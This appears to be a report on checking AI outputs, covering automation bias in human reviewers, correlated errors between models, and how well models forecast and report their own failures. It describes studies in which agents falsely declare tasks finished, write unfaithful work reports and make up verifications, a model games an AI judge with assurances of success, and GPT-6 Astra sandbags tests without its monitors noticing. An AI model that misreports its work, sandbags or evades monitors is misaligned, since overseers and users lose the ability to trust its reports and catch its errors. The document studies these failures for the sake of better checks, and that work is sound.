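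Measuring an output can reveal faults that looking at it misses. In EngiWorld, the checking programs reopen the finished files and measure lengths, connections and simulated loads against the requirements. Gao and colleagues also let agents that work by text command view images, including images of their own designs. On tasks without a reference drawing, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 48.1 to 41.5 out of 100 when it could view images, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 33.3 to 36.6. An image can show that a hole is present but not that its depth is exact, and it can prompt an agent to revise something that was already right. The differences are modest and go in both directions, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that an extra visual check will help.

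Comparing the output with a source record catches a different set of errors. For the practice, the nearest source is the letter. Code can search the letter for every drug and dose on the list and flag any that are missing, which catches most invented entries. Searching in the other direction, from the letter to the list, catches omissions. Neither search catches an old dose on the list that the specialist changed partway through the letter, because both doses are in the letter.

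The patient's existing record is another possible source. If the letter's list omits a drug that the patient has taken for years, that is a good reason to check. But specialists often write because they have changed something, so many of the differences will be correct. After a few months, the record will also contain the assistant's own earlier output, so an error the assistant repeats will match the record and seem correct.

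### A different model

Code can't judge what a sentence means, so organisations often have a second model do the task, then compare the two answers. This catches an error unless the second model makes the same mistake.

Different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

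Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design, which suggests choosing a checker from another supplier. But more accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even after allowing for company and design. An organisation that pairs the two most accurate models may therefore get less protection than it expects.

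Suppose the first model gets 50 of 1,000 letters wrong, and the second also gets 25 of those 50 wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer in 60% of those 25 cases, 15 errors pass unnoticed and the comparison flags the other 35. The true figure for letters could be higher or lower than 60%. Matching errors may be less likely in free text than in multiple-choice answers because there are more ways to be wrong, but two models that both leave out the same dose make the same error, and the comparison won't flag it.

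Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

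That comparison is a little unfair to voting, since the panel included some weak models. It is better to compare the vote with the result we would expect if the models' errors were independent. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and a majority of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. The vote fell far short of this because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Some of these shared failures occurred because several of the hardest questions referred to a document that nobody had given the models, a problem that changing the model doesn't fix.

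In forecasting, a panel of models can add little to a single model. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula that discounts letters from the same clinic, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones. The gap between models and humans is large, even though part of the models' correlation probably comes from surprising events, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human range comes from earlier research on other forecasts.

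A second model will be more useful if it works from different material from the first. If it reads the scanned page, for example, it might notice crossings-out that are missing from the practice's plain-text letters. On a faint fax, however, both models would have to read the same blurred digit.

A second model used to grade the first one's answers can also miss errors that both models make. Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of grading by using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and it overrated models from its own company the most. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. An organisation that uses a strong model to grade a cheap one is therefore likely to underestimate the cheap model's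 error rate. Kim and colleagues advise checking each pairing of model and grader against known answers.

### The same model, reviewing its own work

Asking the same model again is the least independent check. Voting over repeated answers removes random errors but makes systematic ones look correct. Asking the model to review its answer may instead correct an oversight, but it may also change something that was right.

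Whether the review helps depends on how often each of these happens. Suppose the model reviews the 1,000 outputs with 50 errors and corrects 20 of the errors. If it also spoils 3% of the 950 good outputs, it adds 28 or 29 new errors and leaves the practice worse off. In this example, the review helps only if the model spoils fewer than about 2.1% of the good outputs. This limit is lower for systems that are already more accurate. One way to avoid the new errors is to let the model flag an output without changing it, and then treat the flag like any other check.

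EngiWorld gives an idea of how often agents stop without noticing they have failed. Gao and colleagues ran seven models on 306 of the tasks and sorted the runs that scored zero by how they ended. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 87% of these failures ended with the agent declaring the task complete. The figure was 74% for Claude Opus 5 and 40% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which more often ran out of turns. In one run, an agent gave a mounting hole a role that didn't match the original circuit board, then stated in its final report that it had met all the requirements.

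These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't give the chance that a finished task is wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol's scores imply that it was mistaken at least half the times it said it had finished. The tasks are very hard, and an office deployment should do far better, but an agent's word that it has finished is still no substitute for a check. The results don't show how many of these errors the agents would have found if the harness had made them review their work before stopping.

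In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an engineer's account of trying to build such a review. He was having Claude design web pages and write whole applications over several hours. When he asked agents to evaluate their own work, they confidently praised it even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst for design, which has no definitive test, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with verifiable results.

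His remedy was to have a separate agent, the evaluator, judge the work. The evaluator received written criteria with a minimum score for each. If the work fell below any minimum, the agent that had built it received the evaluator's criticisms and tried again. Both agents used the same underlying model, Claude, but had different roles and instructions. The evaluator also gathered fresh evidence by opening the running application in a browser and clicking through it as a user would.

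Separating the roles didn't make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this for several rounds before he found its grading reasonable. He found this much easier than making the builder critical of its own work. Even after tuning, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

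In the account's one direct comparison, a single agent working alone built a game-making program in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. The full system, which had a planner as well as an evaluator, built one that the system's developer could play, though it had rough edges and cost more than 20 times as much. This is one example, judged by the developer himself, and the planner may account for some of the improvement. The logs are better evidence that the evaluator itself helped. When a later version built a music program, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button didn't capture any sound. Trying a feature reveals such faults, which are easy to miss in the code.

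The engineer concluded that the evaluator was worth its cost only for work near the limit of what the model could do reliably alone. For the practice, that would mean using one only on the long letters. A reviewing agent can also attach a confidence score to its verdict, but the score needs testing like any other prediction.

### Human reviewers

A pharmacist who lists the medicines herself before seeing the assistant's answer provides about as independent a check as the practice can get, but she does the whole job and the assistant saves her no work. Most organisations instead show the reviewer a finished draft and ask her to approve it. This takes less work, but people who see the machine's answer first tend to accept it even when it's wrong, which is known as *automation bias*, so human review needs its own failure profile.

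The most useful measure of how often reviewers catch AI errors comes from a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply, and edited the drafts before sending them. Four drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two thirds of these, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

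A detection rate of one third limits every other check that relies on a person. If an automatic check flags 40 of 50 errors but the reviewer corrects only a third of those, she fixes about 13 and 37 remain. A flag that points to the mismatch ("the letter mentions seven doses, the list has six") should help her do better than the doctors in the simulation, who had no hint. The practice can test this by planting errors in the flagged letters and counting how many she corrects.

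Flawed AI suggestions can mislead even doctors who have had training in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into one group's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians used the suggestions, and those who received the flawed ones did significantly worse. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether it gave any protection.

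Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. A small simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found much less bias at the higher level of training, though the paper calls for larger studies to confirm the size of the effect.

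How well human review works also depends on the type of error. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, reports that human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is far better than the doctors did with the draft replies. One plausible reason is that a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a language model's errors read smoothly. The paper also warns that omissions are especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Human reviewers are therefore probably bad at catching the practice's most common failure.

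These experiments may exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, since researchers planted far more errors than a good system makes. A randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians were simply adopting a chatbot's content. A classifier couldn't reliably identify which notes came from physicians whose patients had used the chatbot. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying wholesale, but it doesn't show how often they would catch an error. Rarer errors could also make reviewers less watchful, and the pharmacist at the practice would see about 33 correct lists for each faulty one.

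There is little good evidence that showing the model's reasoning guards against its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), revealing the reasoning did not reduce the effect of a biased answer on physicians, though the estimates are too imprecise to show much about the size of the effect. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reaches a similar conclusion about explanations generally and adds that they can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. An explanation comes from the same model as the answer, so it is not an independent check.

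A warning tied to the particular case did better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from the average judgement of three models from different families. The second group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

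The gain could be small, and the trial can't separate the traffic light's effect from the accuracy figure's. The models behind the traffic light also make correlated errors. When all three share ChatGPT's mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer, which may be worse than no light. An organisation that adopts this design should count how often wrong answers get a green light in its own deployment.

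Making the answer easier to check is another promising approach, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more as checking becomes harder. The harness could show each dose next to the line of the letter it came from. For omissions, it should show the letter and highlight every drug name that has no entry on the list, so that the pharmacist can see possible omissions.

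### Legal citations: a case that code can only half check

Language models sometimes invent the statutes and past rulings that legal arguments rest on. Manrique and colleagues note that lawyers and judges in several countries have pasted such text into filings and decisions without verifying it. In their own test, the models also wrote free-text answers with citations. A language model with a detailed scoring guide classified the legal norms cited in answers to a sample of 350 questions, and legal experts scored part of the sample without seeing its marks. About half of the cited norms were correct, and the rest were either the wrong norm or one that doesn't exist.

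A system that can search a legal database should cite more accurately than these models, which had no internet access, but searching doesn't eliminate errors. Manrique and colleagues cite an earlier American study of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, two commercial products that retrieve real legal documents before answering. The products gave incorrect answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

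Invented citations and real but irrelevant ones need different checks. A program can check for invented citations by extracting each citation from a legal draft and looking up its number in an official database. Checking whether a real ruling supports the argument requires comparing what the court decided with what the lawyer is claiming. Code can partly automate other checks that fall between these two.

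| Question about the citation | Check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ruling or article exist? | Code looks up its number in an official database | A real ruling on another subject |
| Do the court, date and parties match? | Code compares them with the official entry | A correctly identified ruling that doesn't help the argument |
| Does the quoted sentence appear in it? | Code searches the full text | A sentence from a dissent, or from the court's summary of the losing side's case |
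| Is it still in force? | Code checks a register of repeals, if there is one; a lawyer checks later rulings | A rule that a later court narrowed without overturning |
| Does it support the claim? | A lawyer reads the passage in context | The lawyer's own misreading |

The lookup has to query the database itself, because a model asked whether its own citation is real may invent a summary of the ruling to go with the name. Some real citations will fail the lookup, for example when a court hasn't yet published a recent ruling or the lawyer's format differs from the official one. A citation that fails should go to a person for review instead of being deleted.

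Suppose a law firm's drafts contain 100 citations, of which 12 are invented and 8 are real but don't support the claim. A lookup that perfectly detects whether each cited document exists will remove the 12 invented citations, but 8 of the remaining 88, about 9%, will still be bad. All 88 will be marked as passed. A lawyer who takes this to mean "verified" may read them less carefully than before, so they should be marked only as "document exists".

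A second model can help with the remaining eight if it has the full text of each ruling. The harness can prompt it to quote the passage that supports the claim, then search the ruling for that quotation. If the model can't provide a quotation, or the quoted words aren't in the ruling, the citation goes to the lawyer first. This replaces part of a judgement about meaning with an exact text comparison, and it saves her from searching through a long ruling. A match doesn't establish that the passage is the court's own view, or that the facts of the two cases are alike.

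How directly an answer addresses the question is a poor guide to which citations need checking. Among the 15 models tested on Colombian law, those whose answers addressed the question most directly tended to be correct less often (a rank correlation of −0.46). Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest relevance score, 0.824 out of 1, but scored only 0.340 for correctness. A lawyer short of time would do better to start with the citations that the outcome of the case depends on, and read those rulings in full.

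## How well AI systems predict and report their own failures

Every check described so far needs something besides the model, such as code, a second model or a pharmacist. Asking the assistant itself would be easier. A clerk can type "are you sure this list is complete?" and get an answer in seconds, and the harness can send the same question after every letter. The answer is a *self-report*, which means anything the system states about its own limits, its chance of success or the quality of its work. There are five kinds of self-report, and each needs a different comparison to test it.

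| Kind of self-report | Example from the practice | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| General statement about limits | "I may miss details in long documents" | The failure profile |
| Forecast before a task | "I have a 90% chance of copying every dose in this letter" | The scored result for that letter |
| Doubt during a task | "I'm now only 60% sure of getting this letter right" | The same result, once the task is over |
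| Confidence afterwards | "I'm 95% sure this list is complete" | The same result |
| Account of the work | "I read all six pages and checked each dose" | The harness's log of what the assistant did |

Evidence that an AI system is reliable in one kind of statement doesn't show that it is reliable in another. An assistant can copy every dose correctly and still falsely claim that it checked each one twice. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) describes a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that attempted one command-line task 32 times and succeeded once. Before starting, the model estimated its chance of success at 18%, which was too high but still a useful warning. When it reviewed the logs of its 32 attempts, it scored 31 as successes.

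### Forecasts before the task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks in separate runs. The team switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast. The results may not hold for models that are allowed to reason before forecasting.

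Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve than to the ones they failed. In the Llama and GPT families, the more capable models were no less overconfident and no better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with capability and the ability to tell them apart seemed to improve, though most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

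Small models overestimate their chance of success more than large ones. Suvarna and colleagues compared two models with 9 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion. Each model forecast its chance of completing a command-line task after reading only the task's description. The table gives the results for the easier of two benchmarks, which has 100 tasks. Each average forecast is the sum of the other two columns.

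| Model | Actual success | Overestimate | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | about 80% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | about 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | about 86% |

The models' forecasts differ much less than their success rates, so the small models look more overconfident mainly because they fail more often. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast 88% success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the harder benchmark, the overestimates grew to 41, 24 and 15 points.

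The team also calculated a Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The two small models did worse than that, scoring between 0.30 and 0.40. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21. Forecasting its overall success rate of 73% for every task would have scored about 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.20, slightly better than the model's own forecasts. An organisation that has measured a model's failure profile already knows its success rate.

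Three models are too few to show that size is the cause. Tmax-9B was built from Qwen3.5-9B and is the same size, yet its overestimate is much smaller because extra training made it better at the tasks.

### Forecasts after repeated failure

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models lower their expectations after repeated failures, as people usually do, when those failures stay in the context. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and let it see all its earlier contracts and their results. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for a correct program or lose $1 for a wrong one. The team ran 512 such sequences and chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. On average, a model would earn nothing by accepting every contract and 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only the tasks it could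 do.

At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast of success was still above 50%, even though the model had failed about half of the tasks it had tried. Some models nevertheless made better decisions. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit, and the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets.

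The models that earned more had barely improved at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. They had mostly become more selective, which let them use the ability they already had. Suppose a model forecasts its chance of success at between 70% and 95% on every contract and accepts anything above 50%. It accepts every contract, so its ranking of the tasks has no effect. If it instead declines the half with the lowest forecasts and succeeds on 60% of the rest, it earns 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.40) = $0.10 per contract offered.

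Barkan and colleagues found that all the models chose fairly rationally given their own forecasts, but lost money because those forecasts were inflated. This suggests that showing the practice's assistant its past omissions could make it more cautious, though the effect will depend on the model. The effect may appear more in which letters the assistant declines than in the percentages it states.

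### Doubt during the work

A reliable warning of failure halfway through a long job would let operators stop it there. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 500 tasks (499 after a technical fault) from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real problems in software projects. After each use of a tool, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

For most models, the estimates did not improve as the models became familiar with each task, although the team had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on the ones they would fail. By the end,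 only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better than at the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that confidence moved in the opposite direction and was just as uninformative. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which the average fix changes 107 lines of code across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the tasks, and a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimates are therefore closer to an assessment by a colleague with identical training than to a self-assessment.

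Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the true success rate of 27%. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point. With Claude and GPT, a harness that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped runs that would have succeeded as well as runs that would have failed.

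One reason may be that agents change direction. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. Halfway through, neither the agents' stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.85.

A web-search agent's confidence became informative only after its last change of direction, and while an agent is still working, nobody can tell whether it will change direction again. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for laureates' teachers, while its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. Then it combined the clues, found the right man and finished at 95%. The early figures described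 searches that it later abandoned. On BrowseComp, the hardest of the web-search benchmarks, 87% of runs had at least one detected change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run.

A good score for predicting failure partway through a task can be misleading. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that results pooled across tasks and steps mix foresight with task difficulty and how far the agent has got. If hard tasks take more steps, an agent that simply lowers its stated confidence at every step will appear to foresee its failures. Comparing runs at the same step and on tasks of similar difficulty removes most of this effect.

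### Confidence in finished work

In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, seeing the finished work didn't make it easier to judge. The table shows the average estimates before the work, after it, and after a reviewer was told to look for bugs first. The ranges are 95% intervals, which the paper doesn't give for two of Gemini's figures.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
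| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The overconfidence is far too large to be due to sampling error. The AUROC figures are much less certain, because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks. All three models distinguished their successes from their failures slightly better before the work than after it, which is surprising because they had less information beforehand, but the intervals overlap almost completely. Only one of the seven intervals lies entirely above 0.5, so most of these results are consistent with guessing.

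Agreement between models was a poor indicator of accuracy. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates of the chance that a fix was correct. In one case, an agent tried to fix a missing field in a library catalogue by adding a single plausible line, but the fix failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct, while the reviewer looking for bugs had given it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the field out.

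The instruction did not clearly make reviewers better at telling correct fixes from faulty ones, although cases like that suggest it does. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on correct fixes and 12 on faulty ones, so subtracting a constant from its original estimates would have had nearly the same effect without a longer review. Gemini's fell by 5 points on correct fixes and 18 on faulty ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Those differences would be useful if they are real, but they could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The longer review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the shorter one.

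These AUROCs are well below the 0.85 that Li and colleagues found for confidence at the end of a search. The kind of task probably explains part of the gap. An agent that has found a candidate headmaster can check him against every clue in the question, whereas a programming agent has to satisfy tests it hasn't seen. The experiments also used different models, and in the search experiment the estimate came from the agent that had done the work. No experiment has separated these explanations, so an organisation can't assume that its own task will resemble either one. Copying doses is closer to the search task, because the answer can be checked against the letter, but nothing in the answer itself shows that a dose was forgotten.

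More recent models still overstate their confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also made up facts slightly more often. This can happen when a model declines fewer questions. For example, out of 100 questions, one model might answer 60 correctly and 15 wrongly and decline 25, while its successor answers 66 correctly and 17 wrongly and declines 17.

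### Whether the account of the work is true

After a long job, an agent usually reports what it did. That report can be wrong even when the work succeeded, or honest even when the job is unfinished. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the logs of the work they described. The reports were randomly sampled from real conversations between programmers and coding agents, and 162 of them (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the log supported.

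Because a report usually makes several claims, the share of claims that are unfaithful is lower than the share of reports that contain one. Yang and colleagues' published detection rates imply that about 480 of 2,356 claims, or a fifth, were unfaithful.

The team examined 339 other claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, to see what kinds of claims go wrong. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place and the change never reached the person who asked for it. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the old version, which was still running. Such reports are hard to doubt because much of the work behind them was real. Users may be more likely to notice and challenge a false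 "done" than a wrong technical explanation, so the 69% may not hold for all unfaithful claims.

Fixing a problem took a median of three further messages from the user, and one case in ten took nine or more. Of those messages, 40% expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% of messages from other conversations.

Checking an agent's report against the log works much better than trusting the report. The team gave GPT-6 Astra both documents and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct. A version of the checker that looked systematically for each known type of false claim found 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Some of the false alarms were pedantic. In one case, the checker flagged that the agent had never confirmed a file existed, although the installation that would normally create it had succeeded. The team also supplied the labels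 that define a correct alarm, so other organisations may get somewhat lower figures.

The system cards of the newest models contain less information than an organisation would like about how well the models predict and report their own failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but misaligned behaviour covers much more than false reports, so the figure doesn't show how often Astra describes unfinished work as finished. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists examples from that model's system card, including one where Claude falsely said it was monitoring pull requests (proposed changes to a program) and another where it made up a verification.

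An agent's account of why it acted deserves even less trust. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned them in only a minority of cases. The practice's harness should therefore record which pages it sent and which tools the assistant used, so that nobody has to rely on the assistant's account of either.

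### Why self-reports go wrong

A model's general statements about its limits can be wrong because it learns about AI systems from text that people wrote before it existed. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with training data up to May, so nearly everything it learned about language models concerned older ones. Unless the developer adds newer information, a model may describe its predecessors' weaknesses as its own. No training text could contain its omission rate on the practice's letters. This explanation for the errors is plausible but hard to test, because developers rarely disclose what they teach a model about itself.

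Judging finished work brings a different problem, because plausible output raises a model's confidence even when the output is wrong. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, a model estimated the chance of successfully adding a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before seeing any code, it estimated 45% and correctly identified the main risk, that the programmer would have to know an exact technical name without being able to look it up. After seeing tidy code with a name filled in, it estimated 82%, but the code failed. The consultants had a similar experience with GPT-4, whose wrong recommendations read well.

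Favouritism towards their own work doesn't seem to be the main cause of models' overconfidence. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own fixes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about their own fixes and each other's.

Training may also reward confidence. If a grader gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model trained on such scores learns to guess. Grading that treats a confident tone as a sign of success has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, which learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its scores from an AI judge went up while its accuracy stayed the same. Not every grader has this weakness. In another case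 they cite, persuasive answers with no relevant content won less than 1% of comparisons before a different judge.

A developer could reward honest forecasts with the Brier score. If the true chance of success is p and the model's forecast is q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. But rewarding forecasts this way requires retraining the model, which an organisation that only uses it usually can't do.

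### What a model can learn about itself that an outsider can't

People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, which philosophers call *privileged access*. If language models had something like it, their self-reports could contain information that no outside predictor could get from the letter and the answer. Without it, a good outside predictor could replace the self-reports, though asking the assistant may still be convenient.

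Some experiments support the view that models have limited access to information about themselves that outside observers lack. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey reports adding the internal pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and asking whether it noticed anything. Claude models sometimes did. Lindsey concludes that they have a limited, functional form of introspective awareness, but warns that apparent introspection is often an illusion. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that models can sometimes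 state a rule that they learned in training but that was never spelled out for them.

Other experiments found that apparent introspection could be ordinary inference. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a dispute over whether a model can tell its own "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Models seemed able to, but when Song and colleagues asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models usually reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. Another model that read the same request and sentence could guess the temperature just as well. In a separate study of judgements about grammar, models predicted themselves better than they predicted other models, but this was largely due to similarity, since a closely related model did about as well.

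Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested the favourable results. In one earlier experiment, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, and the model had learned to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could predict them at least as well from the words alone. When they defined the groups so that a sentence's meaning gave no clue to its group, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

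Singh and colleagues also repeated the test with added concepts on four open models. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and used the wording of the prompt to push the model towards the concept. The models often reported these trials as tampering too, even when the instructions explained the difference. They seemed to detect something unusual without being able to tell whether it came from their activations or the prompt. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, so his result might still hold for those.

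*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed, which seems fair. Much of the dispute about introspection doesn't matter to an organisation that wants to catch missing doses. A signal that only detects something unusual would still be useful if unusual states tended to accompany errors. Singh and colleagues require more than that to call it introspection, because they are studying how minds work. The practical test is whether adding the assistant's confidence to page count and scan quality predicts errors better than those two features do alone. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 often says that it cannot introspect reliably, but that statement is also a self-report that needs testing.

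### False reports of inability

A system can also wrongly report that it can't do a task. The practice's assistant might say "I can't read handwritten corrections" because older systems couldn't, and send every letter that has them back to the pharmacist. This mistake is harder to notice than false confidence, which eventually causes errors in the records. A declined letter produces no answer to score, so the problem can waste the pharmacist's time for months.

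In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, models underestimated their chances of success less often than they overestimated them. They gave less than a 30% chance to 11% of the tasks that succeeded, and at least a 70% chance to 62% of those that failed. The balance can shift quickly during a task. When Claude was three quarters of the way through, it predicted too few successes.

A model may also perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this in tests without its monitors noticing. The testers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that it sandbags in ordinary use. Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfidence makes one form of sandbagging easier to spot. Suppose a model can do 60% of a test, forecasts 90%, and is told to score exactly 40%. A model with accurate forecasts would hit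 that target, but this one will make an honest attempt at only 40/90, or about 44%, of the questions and score about 27%, which is far enough below expectation that it would attract attention.

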